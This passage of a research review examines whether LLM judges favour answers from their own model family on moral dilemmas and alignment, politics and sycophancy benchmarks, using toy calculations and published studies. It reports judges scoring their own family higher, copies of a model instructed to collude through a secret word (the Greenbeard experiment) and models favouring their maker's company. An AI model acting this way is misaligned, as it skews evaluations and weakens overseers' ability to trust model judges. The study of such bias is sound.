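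By contrast, the rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), which measures how open a speaker is to other views, awards up to four points for hedging such as "I think" or "it depends". It gives little or no credit for filler that doesn't limit the claim. Answer C could gain points under this rubric for the same wording that might lose it a point under Petrova and Burden's.

Self-preference persists when judges have no rubric. Ansari and colleagues asked their eight judges to rank answers to 100 medical questions on overall quality, with no criteria. Seven still ranked their own answers significantly higher than the other judges did. The exception was Qwen 3.8 27B, whose bias was 0.16 places (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.35). The wording of the original criteria therefore can't explain most of the bias, although the judges could still have been applying their own standards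 of style.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have varied the amount of hedging in answers to moral dilemmas, with the verdict fixed, and compared judges from several families. The peer-review experiment comes closest, but it used scientific papers.

Researchers could take blunt answers such as A and B and create versions of each that add empty hedges, real moral considerations, or neutral sentences to control for length. People or a model from outside all the judges' families should write these versions. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took a similar precaution when they used Gemini to rewrite moral dilemmas and left it out of the judging. Two reviewers also checked 100 of those rewrites and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. A similar check could confirm that adding a hedge hadn't changed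 an answer's verdict.

The researchers would also need to know how much each family normally hedges on the same dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva subtract the number of uncertain words, such as "perhaps" and "seems", from the number of confident ones, such as "clearly" and "definitely", and report the result per 100 words. Answer C contains none of these four words, so the count would need a broad word list and some checking by human readers. Model judges may not be reliable enough to do this checking. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), nine models judged whether answers to political prompts hedged, and they changed an average of 54 percent of their yes-or-no verdicts when a user kept claiming that other reviewers disagreed.

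Judges from each family would then score every version several times. If all the judges lowered their scores by the same amount when an answer hedged, they would share a general dislike of hedging. If GPT models hedged more than Claude models, and GPT judges penalised hedging less than Claude judges did for both verdicts, A and B, hedging would explain some of the family preference. Both verdicts need testing because a judge that would tell Ruth may score A above B however much either hedges.

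## When a judge prefers its family's answer to a dilemma, is that bias or agreement about values?

Suppose GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini would both tell Ruth about her son. If GPT-5 Mini scores GPT-5's answer higher than outside judges do, it may be favouring the advice, the familiar wording or both. We can't tell which from the score alone, and Daniel's question has no answer key like the ones Chen and colleagues used.

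### Two causes in one number

An example with invented numbers shows how the two causes mix. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 points to any answer that reaches the verdict the judge would reach, and 0.1 points to any answer in its family's wording. Models from its family share its verdict on 80 percent of dilemmas, and models from other families on 50 percent. The answers are otherwise equally good.

Family answers then gain 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.50 points on average, and outsiders' answers gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference is the family lift:

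Family lift = 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 points

Of the 0.25 points the judge adds to its family's answer, 0.15 come from agreement about values and 0.10 from familiar wording. A researcher who sees only the total can't tell this judge from one that ignores the verdict and adds all 0.25 points for familiar wording.

Keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge, as Awuni and colleagues did, doesn't separate bias from agreement about values. A GPT answer gets an average of 0.50 extra points from a GPT judge and 0.25 from an outside judge that shares its verdict half the time, so the difference is again 0.25. Shared verdicts and familiar wording both depend on which model is judging which, so both contribute to the judge-respondent interaction.

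The lift is also a poor measure of how much judges reward agreement with their verdicts. If models from other families shared the judge's verdict 80 percent of the time too, which could happen if all families have similar values, the lift would shrink to 0.10, even though the judge would still be adding half a point for agreement.

### Separating them with four answers

A two-by-two design varies the verdict and the wording independently. Researchers first ask the GPT judge what Daniel should do. Then a GPT model and a Claude model each write two answers, one for telling Ruth and one against. If the judge would tell her, the toy model predicts these extra points:

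| | GPT wording | Claude wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell her" (the judge's verdict) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "Don't tell her" | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Changing the verdict moves the score by 0.5 in either column, and changing the wording moves it by 0.1 in either row. This is harder to see in ordinary benchmark data, because 80 percent of the family's answers fall in the top left cell and few fall in the cell below it.

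A real judge may not simply add the two bonuses. If the top left cell were 0.8, familiar wording would add 0.3 points to an answer the judge agreed with but only 0.1 to one it didn't. A test that used only one verdict would miss this difference.

The GPT model may just write better, so judges from other model families need to score the same four answers. If Claude judges also score the GPT wording 0.1 points higher, the GPT judge isn't favouring its family.

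An answer expresses values through its reasons as well as its verdict. Two answers could both recommend telling Ruth, one because she asked and the other because she has little time. A judge that shares the first reason may prefer the first answer, and researchers using this design would attribute that preference to wording. Researchers could avoid this by having a model from outside the judges' families reword each answer while keeping its reasons.

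### How close existing experiments come

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) describes an experiment that varied only the verdict, on questions with no consensus answer. A model wrote an answer of up to 100 words for each side, a second copy of the model checked that neither answer conceded to the other side, and a third copy judged them. Because the same model wrote both answers, the judge's preference for one side couldn't depend on who wrote the answer. This experiment covers only the left column of the table.

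The researchers also replaced the answers with bare replies such as "Yes" or "No", and the judges scored them very low. A shared verdict therefore doesn't earn a high score without supporting reasoning, at least when judges are asked to assess helpfulness and depth. The toy model's fixed half-point bonus doesn't account for this.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* includes an experiment that tests whether a judge prefers its own verdict or its own wording, although it uses reading-comprehension questions with right answers. The researchers took questions the judge had got wrong and swapped the explanations, so that the judge chose between its own answer with a competitor's explanation and the competitor's correct answer with an explanation the judge had written. In the table, this compares the top right cell with the bottom left, and the toy judge would favour its own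 verdict by 0.5 to 0.1.

The three larger judges, DeepSeek-V3 and two Llama 4 models, became more likely to pick the competitor's choice once their own explanation supported it, while the two smaller judges became more likely to stay with their original wrong choice. However, a strong model that has to defend the right answer may find good evidence for it, so the larger judges may have responded to a better argument rather than to familiar wording.

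Another approach is to hold the conclusion fixed and change only the author. Roytburg and colleagues did this in a check on their stand-in control, which replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's. They repeated the analysis using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise, so agreement with its own conclusion doesn't explain why a judge still preferred its own text. For Daniel's question, this would mean comparing GPT's "Tell her" only with other families' "Tell her". In the toy model, that comparison gives 0.10, the effect of wording alone.

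Some evidence suggests that wording affects how models judge moral arguments in particular. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a model on dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding it according to its own judgments of which argument was better. Its ratings of argument quality resembled those of human annotators, but the model also took on the register that its judgments rewarded. Its verdicts became more consistent across changes in the order of the material, but its moral judgment did not improve. The model judged only its own arguments, so the experiment can't show whether an outside judge would have rewarded a different register.

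### The case for accepting value agreement

Any judge, whether a language model or a human panel, has to weigh honesty against kindness to choose between "Tell her" and "Don't tell her". A judge that prefers "Tell her" because of the advice itself would also mark down a model from its own family that recommended silence. In the toy model, an outsider that agrees with the judge gets 0.5 extra points, while a family member that disagrees gets 0.1. The family gains from the points for agreement only because its members often give the advice the judge would give.

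Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *JudgeProfile* that judges differ in their standards. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and explicit uncertainty. They then estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute when choosing a winner.

Judges agreed about the answers' attributes far more than about the winners. After the researchers excluded two judges with severe position bias, pairs of judges that picked different winners still agreed on which answer had more of an attribute in 85.9 percent of comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans because they disagreed about whether specificity or insight should count for more. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found the first more insightful.

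The estimated weights were highly reproducible for each judge but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. They also differed within a family, so judges from the same developer don't necessarily apply the same standards. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

The same pattern could explain a split over Ruth. Two judges might agree that A is more honest and B is kinder, but still prefer different answers. If so, reading the answers better wouldn't settle the disagreement, and Cao and colleagues point out that it can't determine whose standards a judge should follow. But most of their material was general chat and instruction following rather than dilemmas, and they didn't test whether a judge's weights favour its own family's answers. Judges also agreed less about some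 important attributes. When they picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2 percent of the time.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* concludes that removing self-preference completely would mean separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct. On Daniel's question, that would leave the judge with no basis for choosing an answer.

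### The case for calling it an error

The objection is that if a benchmark is presented as ranking models by the quality of their moral reasoning, a model shouldn't be able to climb the ranking just by giving the verdicts the judge prefers. In the toy model, an outsider that raised its agreement with the judge from 50 to 80 percent would gain 0.15 points without reasoning any better, and could lose them if the judge were replaced.

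Factual questions show how this can go wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges decide whether free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions were correct, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure how similarly each judge and respondent answered:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

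Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. A similarity of 0 means the two models agree no more often than that, and 1 means they always agree.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that answered more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Adjusting for the accuracy of the models being judged lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67 percent of answers from Llama 3.1 70B. But on the multiple-choice questions, the Llama model was right 51 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41 percent.

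A judge also scored unrelated models higher when their answers matched its own, as we would expect if it graded against its own answers. Goel and colleagues could call this a bias because they had the correct answers. A judge of dilemmas may grade by its own values in the same way, but there is no answer key that would reveal it.

*BiasScope* (2026), a study of automated ways to find biases in judges, defines "moral bias" as judging by one's own moral standards. But the harm given in the definition is that a judge may dismiss accurate information that conflicts with those standards. A judge would make that mistake if it ignored Ruth's direct question because it preferred silence, but not if it took the question into account and still preferred silence.

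A judge can also make a contested question look settled. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that model judges picked a winner about as often when human annotators disagreed as when they agreed. A ranking built from such verdicts would not show that many people would have chosen the other answer.

Whether value agreement is an error therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A developer can reasonably use Claude's agreement to find out which models share Claude's values, but using it to measure moral reasoning also requires an argument that Claude's verdicts are right. An extra 0.1 points for familiar wording is an error in both cases, because the familiarity has nothing to do with the advice or the reasons for it.

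Writing the standard down is one remedy, but its wording also affects scores. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, matched criteria that human experts had written for *MoReBench* with model-written criteria that made the same or nearly the same moral point. A judge then checked the same response against both criteria in each pair. Responses met 81.4 percent of the human-written criteria and 89.4 percent of the model-written ones. Among the pairs closest in meaning, the figures were 89.1 and 93.1 percent. Zhu and Lazar found that the human versions often added conditions, for example by requiring a solution to be both suitable and humane. The gap shows that two versions of almost the same standard can produce different scores, but it may come from these added conditions rather than from a preference for a model's wording.

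### EigenBench: a consensus of judges that disagree

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) gives the judges a written constitution, which lists criteria for a value such as kindness, and lets each judge interpret it differently. The final score measures how well a model fits the constitution in the combined opinion of all the models, so the paper doesn't claim that the score is independent of the judges.

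Two models answer a scenario, usually a question from the Reddit forum AskReddit, without seeing the constitution. A judge writes a reflection on each answer, then picks the one that fits the constitution better or declares a tie. The judge isn't told which model wrote which answer, and if swapping the order of the answers changes the winner, the result counts as a tie.

A statistical model then gives each respondent a list of numbers called a disposition, and each judge a matching list called a lens. The lens describes how much the judge responds to each aspect of the answers. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives the respondent's strength in that judge's eyes:

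Strength of model j for judge i = exp(lens of i · disposition of j)

Suppose the two aspects are honesty and kindness, although the real ones have no preset labels. An honest model has the disposition (1, 0) and a kind model has (0, 1). A judge with the lens (1, 0.2) gives the honest model a strength of e^1 and the kind model a strength of e^0.2, so ignoring ties, it prefers the honest model 69 percent of the time. A judge with the lens (0.2, 1) prefers the kind model, also 69 percent of the time.

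These strengths are converted into a trust matrix, T, in which T(i, j) is roughly the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of all. Each model's final score, t, is its average trust from all the judges, weighted by the judges' own scores:

t(j) = sum over all judges i of t(i) × T(i, j)

A judge that scores well on kindness therefore gets more weight in scoring other models' kindness. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting may not suit every trait, since a plainspoken model isn't necessarily a good judge of plain speaking.

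Suppose the honest model uses the honesty lens and the kind model uses the kindness lens. Each gives itself a trust weight of 0.69 and the other 0.31. Their preferences cancel, and both score 0.5. If the kind model were even-handed, the honest model would score 0.617. A simple average of the two judges would give it 0.595, so weighting by trust slightly amplifies a one-sided preference.

The same figures would appear if the honest model preferred its own writing regardless of honesty. The statistical model has no separate term for authorship, so it would represent that preference as a lens that suits the language model's own disposition. EigenBench therefore combines value agreement and self-preference in the same numbers. The paper describes the judge as a third model, but its sampling rule draws judges from the whole population, with no stated exception for a model's own answers. Whether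 or not models judge their own answers, the trust matrix includes each model's trust in itself.

### What EigenBench's tests can detect

None of EigenBench's tests isolates self-preference. In the human comparison, seven people, including some of the researchers, judged eight models' answers for kindness, in about 50 scenarios each. The researchers measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in their trust in each of the eight models. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model judge. The first figure includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros it is about 0.366, so people were closer on average to the model judges than to one another.

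This is good evidence that the models' readings of kindness are not unusual, but it could easily miss self-preference. On average, a judge gives each model 0.125 of its trust. If a judge raised its trust in itself from 0.125 to 0.145, its distance from any person would change by at most 0.04. A better test would compare how much each model trusts itself with how much the seven people trust it.

The second test was for bias towards the constitution's author. Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles by the philosopher Russell Kirk, and the researchers ran the benchmark with each version. Models' ratings varied by a standard deviation of at most 16 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, with no apparent advantage for the author. However, the same five models were only 24 points apart on conservatism in the main experiment, so a small advantage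 would be hard to see. More importantly, comparing the constitutions wouldn't reveal whether a judge favoured its own answers, because it would do so under all five.

The Greenbeard experiment, in an appendix, tested deliberate favouritism. It is named after a thought experiment in biology about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one. The researchers told copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to put the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer containing it. They added one to five of these copies to a group of three ordinary personas. The copies' scores rose quickly as more were added, although they didn't always follow the instruction. The ordinary personas' scores barely changed relative to one another.

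The secret word has nothing to do with kindness, so the experiment shows that a mark with no moral content can raise a group's scores. It doesn't show that models favour models from their own family without being told to. If they do, families with more members on the panel would benefit most. EigenBench's largest run had 37 models, including six from OpenAI and four Claude models.

Adding and removing models gives weak evidence of family preference. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was added to a group that included Claude 4 Sonnet, Sonnet's rating rose by 13 points. But GPT-4.1's rose by 10 in the same comparison, and Haiku's rating was 7 points lower with Sonnet in the group than without it. A consistent preference for Claude models should have raised both Claude ratings.

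Another of the experiments could better separate values from authorship. The researchers gave five models five personas each, including a utilitarian and a Taoist, and had the 25 combinations judge one another. They report that persona explained 79 percent of the variation in scores and the underlying model 21 percent, but those figures describe the respondent's persona and model, not whether either matched the judge's. The same judgments could show whether a utilitarian Claude scores a utilitarian GPT higher than it scores a Taoist Claude. Personas change wording as well as values, so this comparison wouldn't separate values from authorship perfectly, but it would come much closer to the two-by-two design than any of the published tests.

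## What have benchmarks of ethics, politics and character found when they checked their judges?

EigenBench's tests couldn't isolate self-preference. Several other benchmarks of ethics, politics and character have checked their judges for it or for related biases, and none found that judges consistently favour their own family. But most of the checks were small or indirect, and some could not have detected family preference.

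### Claude as a judge of Claude

Petrova and Burden's alignment benchmark used a Claude judge, and Claude models topped it. To check the judge, they had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 of the same transcripts, then compared how far each judge put Claude models above the rest.

| Judge | Average score (1–5) | Standard deviation | Claude models' lead over other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.06 | 1.39 | 0.34 |
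| GPT-5.2 | 3.43 | 1.54 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.15 | 1.60 | 0.35 |

Of the three judges, the Claude judge gave Claude models the smallest lead. Because the judges use the scale differently, Petrova and Burden also adjusted for each judge's average and spread, which left a bias of 0.01 points. Dividing each lead by the judge's standard deviation gives a similar result, with leads of 0.245 from the Claude judge, 0.253 from the GPT judge and 0.219 from the Gemini judge. The Claude figure is about 0.01 above the average of the other two.

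Petrova and Burden argue that if the Claude judge were rewarding Claude's style rather than its behaviour, judges from other companies wouldn't show the same lead. They conclude that Claude models really do perform better.

They report no margin of error for the 0.01. Given the 0.77 correlation between the Claude and GPT judges' scores and the spreads in the table, the difference between their two leads would have a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points, depending on how many transcripts came from Claude models. The top Claude model beat GPT-5.2 by only 0.13 points on the full benchmark, so a bias large enough to decide first place could have gone unnoticed.

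The 450 transcripts also differ from the rest of the benchmark. Across all 904 scenarios, the three Claude models averaged 4.55 and the other 21 models averaged 3.61. The Claude models' lead was about a third as large in the checked sample. The sample probably contained easier scenarios or stronger non-Claude models, and the judge might behave differently on the other transcripts.

The Claude judge graded answers using criteria specific to each scenario. In one scenario, a user with depression wants to leave a stable job to become a day trader, against a therapist's advice, and begs the model for encouragement. To pass, an answer must show care, suggest that the therapist may have a point and avoid endorsing the plan. Because the criteria already specify how to balance kindness and honesty, the judge's own values should matter less.

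However, the judge may not rely on the criteria as much as this suggests. When people scored 50 of the transcripts, their scores correlated with Claude's at 0.84, but they often disagreed with Claude about which criteria the answers had met. Agreement was 0.69 for the pass criteria and 0.11 for the fail criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### What does agreement among judges prove?

A judge's lead for Claude models can be split into three parts:

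Lead = real difference in quality + taste shared by all the judges + the judge's own family preference

Subtracting the lead that the outside judges give Claude models from the lead that the Claude judge gives them removes the first two parts and leaves family preference, which was close to zero in this check. The outside judges may also favour their own families, but that would lower the lead they give Claude models and make the Claude judge look more biased. The check is therefore reasonable evidence against a large family preference.

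This result is much weaker evidence that Claude models behave better, because comparing the judges with one another can't reveal a preference they all share. Suppose Claude models were no better than the others but wrote more measured answers, and all three judges added 0.35 points for that. Every judge's scores would put Claude models 0.35 points ahead, and the calculated bias would be zero.

Shared values would have the same effect. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all train their models to put honesty first, judges from all three will prefer answer A ("Tell her") to answer B ("Don't tell her"). This is agreement on values rather than family preference, but a model could still top the ranking because its answers reflect values that the judges share and many people don't.

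If people scored Claude models and their rivals on the same scenarios, their ratings could show whether a judge prefers Claude's answers for their quality or because it shares Claude's taste. Petrova and Burden have human scores for 50 transcripts, but they report only the overall correlation between human and judge scores, not how much higher people scored Claude models than their rivals. That correlation, 0.84 across good and bad answers, could easily be that high even if a judge raised one family's scores by a few tenths of a point.

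In Kasat and colleagues' study of moral stages, three judges applied Kohlberg's general stages rather than criteria written for each dilemma. The average stage was 5.42 with GPT-4 as the judge, 5.47 with Claude Sonnet and 5.35 with Llama 3. But 86 percent of responses fell into the top two stages, which left the judges little room to differ. The 13 respondents included relatives of all three judges, and the averages combine them all, so we can't tell from these figures whether a judge placed its own family higher.

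### Judges with different politics

One way to reduce shared taste is to choose judges that disagree. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 political role-plays. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, and the model has to weigh safety against privacy. Three judges rated each response from 0 to 20 on ten defined traits, such as egalitarianism and deference to authority. The judges were Grok-4.1, which had leaned furthest right in early tests, GPT-4.1 Mini, which had leaned furthest left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been closer to the centre.

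Agreement between pairs of judges, measured with a weighted Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that judges with different political leanings can apply the same definitions similarly, and that their politics had little effect on the ratings.

Khetan and Khetan also take the high agreement as a sign that no single judge dominates the scores. They acknowledge that Claude is both a judge and a respondent. Grok-4.1 is too, and the respondents include a newer model from the GPT judge's family. They didn't test whether any of these judges treated its own family differently. Each judge's family supplied only one of the eight respondents, so a judge could shift that respondent's scores by a few points with little effect on overall agreement.

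The judges also scored three control answers on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). A left-wing answer averaged 50.1, a right-wing one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5. The judges gave the balanced answer very similar scores, but on average they placed it left of centre.

The scoring formula could explain this. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one. Suppose a balanced answer gets 18 out of 20 for nuance, 4 for certainty and the midpoint of 10 for everything else. The formula subtracts 10 from each rating and multiplies by a weight:

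(18 − 10) × 0.875 + (4 − 10) × (−1) = 7 + 6 = 13

The answer scores 13 points to the left without expressing any left-wing view. Answer C, which hedges, would probably also score to the left for the same reason. Three judges can agree almost perfectly and still produce a misleading score if the scale they all use is flawed.

### When one judge is unusual

Disagreement between judges can also be hard to interpret. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) tested whether AI assistants give good spiritual advice to Muslims. Eight systems responded to 140 personal dilemmas and were then pressed to change their advice, for example with flattery or a misquoted religious ruling. The judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, placed each response in one of five bands, from −1 for harmful advice to +1 for advice in the manner of the Prophet Muhammad.

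The Claude judge gave all eight systems higher scores than the Gemini judge did, by an average of 0.22. The gap was second-largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.37, and smallest for Gemini 3.5 Flash. After allowing for the average gap, each judge therefore scored its own family higher than the other judge did, as family preference would predict.

If the eight gaps had fallen in random order, Gemini would have had the smallest and Claude one of the two largest about 4 percent of the time (1/8 × 2/7). The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the pattern was picked out after the results were known. The largest gap belonged to Qwen3-235B, which is related to neither judge, so something other than family affects the gaps. Two judges are also too few to show which one was unusual, as in Cahyono's study. Kadous and Olsen treat the pattern as a hint rather than a confirmed bias.

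Kadous and Olsen count two systems as related to a judge, but there are arguably four. Ansari, an Islamic assistant, runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google makes Gemma 4 31B as well as Gemini. If the Gemini judge favours its family, the gaps for these two systems should also be small. Kadous and Olsen have released both judges' verdicts, so other researchers could check this.

The judges had specific religious texts for every dilemma, so they didn't have to supply their own rulings. In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote a message for a user who wanted to cut off a critical mother for good. It received the lowest band because Islam treats the tie to a parent as binding, though a secular judge might have approved the same answer. The texts determine which advice is right, but the judge still decides whether the answer was merciful enough for the top band, so a preference for a certain tone could still affect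 the score. The two judges chose the same band 66 percent of the time.

A third judge makes it easier to see which one differs from the others. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, meaning giving in to a user who insists on a wrong answer, using questions about images with known answers. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each labelled the same 5,327 responses, which came from these three models and Mistral Small 4. The judges were given the right answer, the model's responses before and after the user's pressure, and a definition of giving in.

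After Islam and colleagues adjusted for judges' strictness and respondents' averages, the results for the judges' own responses went in different directions:

| Judge | Labels of sycophantic reasoning, compared with expected | Labels of sycophantic answers, compared with expected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3 points fewer | 3.3 points fewer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 points more | 6.4 points more |
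| Gemini 3 Flash | No difference | 1.1 points fewer |

Overall, judges had about the same odds of finding sycophantic reasoning in their own responses as in others' (odds ratio 1.02, p = 0.47). Islam and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic self-preference. That is fair for the average, but the GPT judge's leniency and the Claude judge's strictness partly cancelled out. A benchmark that used only one of these judges could still have scored that judge's own model too leniently or too harshly.

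Much of the Claude judge's apparent strictness may come from the Gemini judge. The Gemini judge labelled 31.1 percent of Claude's reasoning as sycophantic, while the other two judges averaged 46.0 percent, yet it was far stricter than they were with the GPT and Mistral models. Its low figure for Claude pulls the three-judge average down to 41.0 percent, which makes both other judges seem strict with Claude. The effect could have been much smaller with a different third judge.

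### Twenty judges of interpersonal dilemmas

One unusual judge has less influence in a larger panel. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had 20 models answer 100 dilemmas about conflicts between people and then judge one another's answers. The dilemmas were based on short cases, such as one in which Sarah learns that her younger brother is being bullied but he begs her not to tell their parents.

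Each judge compared every model's answers with those of a reference model, Qwen1.5-32B, and saw each pair in both orders. The researchers turned the results into scores from 0 to 100, where 50 means level with the reference. They measured self-preference as the score a model gave itself minus the score the whole council gave it.

Twelve of the 20 models favoured themselves, six did the opposite and two showed no difference. On average, models favoured themselves by about 3 points, with results ranging from −8 for Claude 3 Opus and Command R to 21 for Llama 3 8B. If judges were equally likely to overrate or underrate themselves, there would be about a 12 percent chance of at least 12 of the 18 non-zero results being positive. The count alone is therefore weak evidence of a general tendency.

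Llama 3 8B's large bias figure could come from near-random choices. The council gave it a score of 30, so a bias of 21 means it gave itself about 51, and choosing at random would have given it 50. It also switched its choice in about three-quarters of comparisons when the order of the answers changed.

But indecision doesn't explain all of the apparent self-preference. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which a judge stuck to its choice, Llama 3 8B's bias rose to 55 points and the average across judges rose from 3 to 7. Awuni and colleagues also found a stronger preference among stable verdicts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's bias fell from 14 points to −2, so its apparent self-preference was probably indecision. These figures use far less data, since Llama 3 8B was consistent in only about a quarter of its comparisons.

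Family effects were just as mixed. The Llama 3 models showed the strongest preference for their own family, while Mistral Large and Mistral Medium rated their relatives lower than the council did. Removing every model's judgments of itself barely changed the ranking. The choice of reference model may have mattered more. Qwen1.5-110B unexpectedly finished ahead of GPT-4o, and Zhao and colleagues suspect it had an advantage because every answer was compared with one from a smaller Qwen model.

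The judges relied largely on their own sense of what made an answer better rather than on criteria written for each dilemma. In 1,000 of their explanations, the common reasons for preferring an answer were that it was practical, clear or well structured. A judge could choose between answers to Sarah on these grounds without weighing her brother's trust against his safety. If judges did this, the small biases in this study reflect their taste in advice more than their moral values.

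Human ratings couldn't settle which judges were right about individual answers, because people agreed with one another in only 51.9 percent of comparisons, and with the individual model judges about as often. But the council's overall ranking of nine models correlated closely with the human ranking (0.92). All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current judges.

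### A judge's loyalty to its company

A model might protect the company that made it without favouring that company's models, so a check for one bias won't necessarily detect the other. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked 25 kinds of question, such as whether the story was a reason to boycott the company. Judge models from the same companies scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story, using a rubric written for each kind of question.

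When answering questions, models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own company. The estimated effects ranged from 0.036 for OpenAI to 0.148 for xAI, where 1 would mean complete partiality. Finke and Casper then tested whether judges scored answers as more favourable when the story was about the judge's own company. None of the seven effects, which ranged from −0.005 to 0.016, was statistically significant. For xAI, the upper limit of the judges' 95 percent confidence interval was 0.022, far below the 0.148 estimated for its respondents.

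This is good evidence that the judges didn't show the loyalty that some models showed as respondents. But the formula compares the judge's company with the company in the story and doesn't account for which model wrote the answer. Suppose a GPT model and a Claude model both comment on an OpenAI scandal. The test could detect a GPT judge that scored both answers as too favourable to OpenAI, but it wasn't designed to detect one that treated the GPT model's answer differently from the Claude model's.

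Finke and Casper say the result is unsurprising because a biased judge would have to work out which company's model had written the answer. That would be a reason to expect little family preference, but their test didn't measure family preference. A judge could be lenient about a story on its own company without knowing which model wrote the answer, since the story names the company.

Researchers could test for family preference by replacing the story's company with the respondent's company in the formula. The result would need careful interpretation. A high score means that an answer favours the company, not that it is good, so a GPT judge that favoured GPT models might score their answers as more neutral.

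### Choosing a judge by its worst category

*MoReBench* tried to screen out judges with uneven accuracy before using them. Human experts checked responses from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 against the benchmark's criteria for moral reasoning, producing 7,176 reference verdicts. The researchers then scored each candidate judge against these verdicts in five categories: one for each of the three respondents, one for dilemmas in which a model advises a person and one for those in which it acts on its own. They used an F1 score that gives equal weight to criteria a response met and those it missed, and ranked the candidates by their lowest score across the categories.

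GPT-5 had the highest worst-category score, 77.5 out of 100. GPT-oss-120b, the chosen judge, scored 76.3, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74.0. Ranking judges by their worst category would lower the rank of a judge that was accurate overall but unreliable on one respondent's answers, a weakness that an overall average could hide.

But the rule doesn't distinguish wrong passes from wrong fails. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 12 of every 100 criteria for GPT-5 and wrongly fails 12 of every 100 for Claude. It is 88 percent accurate for both, and its F1 scores could be similar. Yet it raises GPT-5's score by 12 points and lowers Claude's by 12, giving GPT-5 a relative advantage of 24 points. Because the criteria come from experts, the judge has less opportunity to apply its own values, but it still has to decide whether a vague or hedged passage meets them.

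Researchers could use the expert verdicts to test for this kind of bias. They would need to count wrong passes and wrong fails separately for each respondent, then check whether GPT judges made more mistakes in GPT-5's favour than other judges did.

### Keeping the judge's family out

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than any of the respondents. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing whether models apply the same standards to different countries. A model analyses an attack by one country on another, then analyses the same attack with the countries swapped. The judge compares the two responses on five defined dimensions, including loaded language and the use of legal standards, and supports its scores with quotations. The main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and none of the seven respondents came from Anthropic.

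Another advantage of this design is that both responses in a pair come from the same model, so a judge that likes the model's style has no reason to prefer one to the other. A judge could still overlook inconsistencies in its own family's answers, so leaving out its relatives is useful.

Abboud and colleagues checked for other problems with the judge. A second judge from another family, GLM-4.7, rescored all the pairs and ranked the models similarly. Both judges then rescored some pairs with the country names hidden, which made little difference. This check could detect a bias for or against a country even if both judges shared it, which comparing their scores could not. Two people also independently scored 50 pairs and agreed reasonably well with the Claude judge.

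Because the benchmark leaves out the judge's family, it can't measure how even-handed Claude is. A developer testing its own models can't leave them out, so it needs either an outside judge or evidence that its own judge treats them fairly. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published evaluations of political even-handedness, which Abboud and colleagues cite as precedents for using a model judge.

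## Is the effect larger on value judgments than on helpfulness?

On medical answers, judges ranked their own work an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven, or 17 percent of the scale. On Petrova and Burden's alignment scenarios, a Claude judge favoured Claude models by 0.01 points on a scale with a range of four, or 0.25 percent. Favouritism seems almost to disappear on value judgments, though most of the difference could come from how the researchers measured it.

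### Why the published figures aren't comparable

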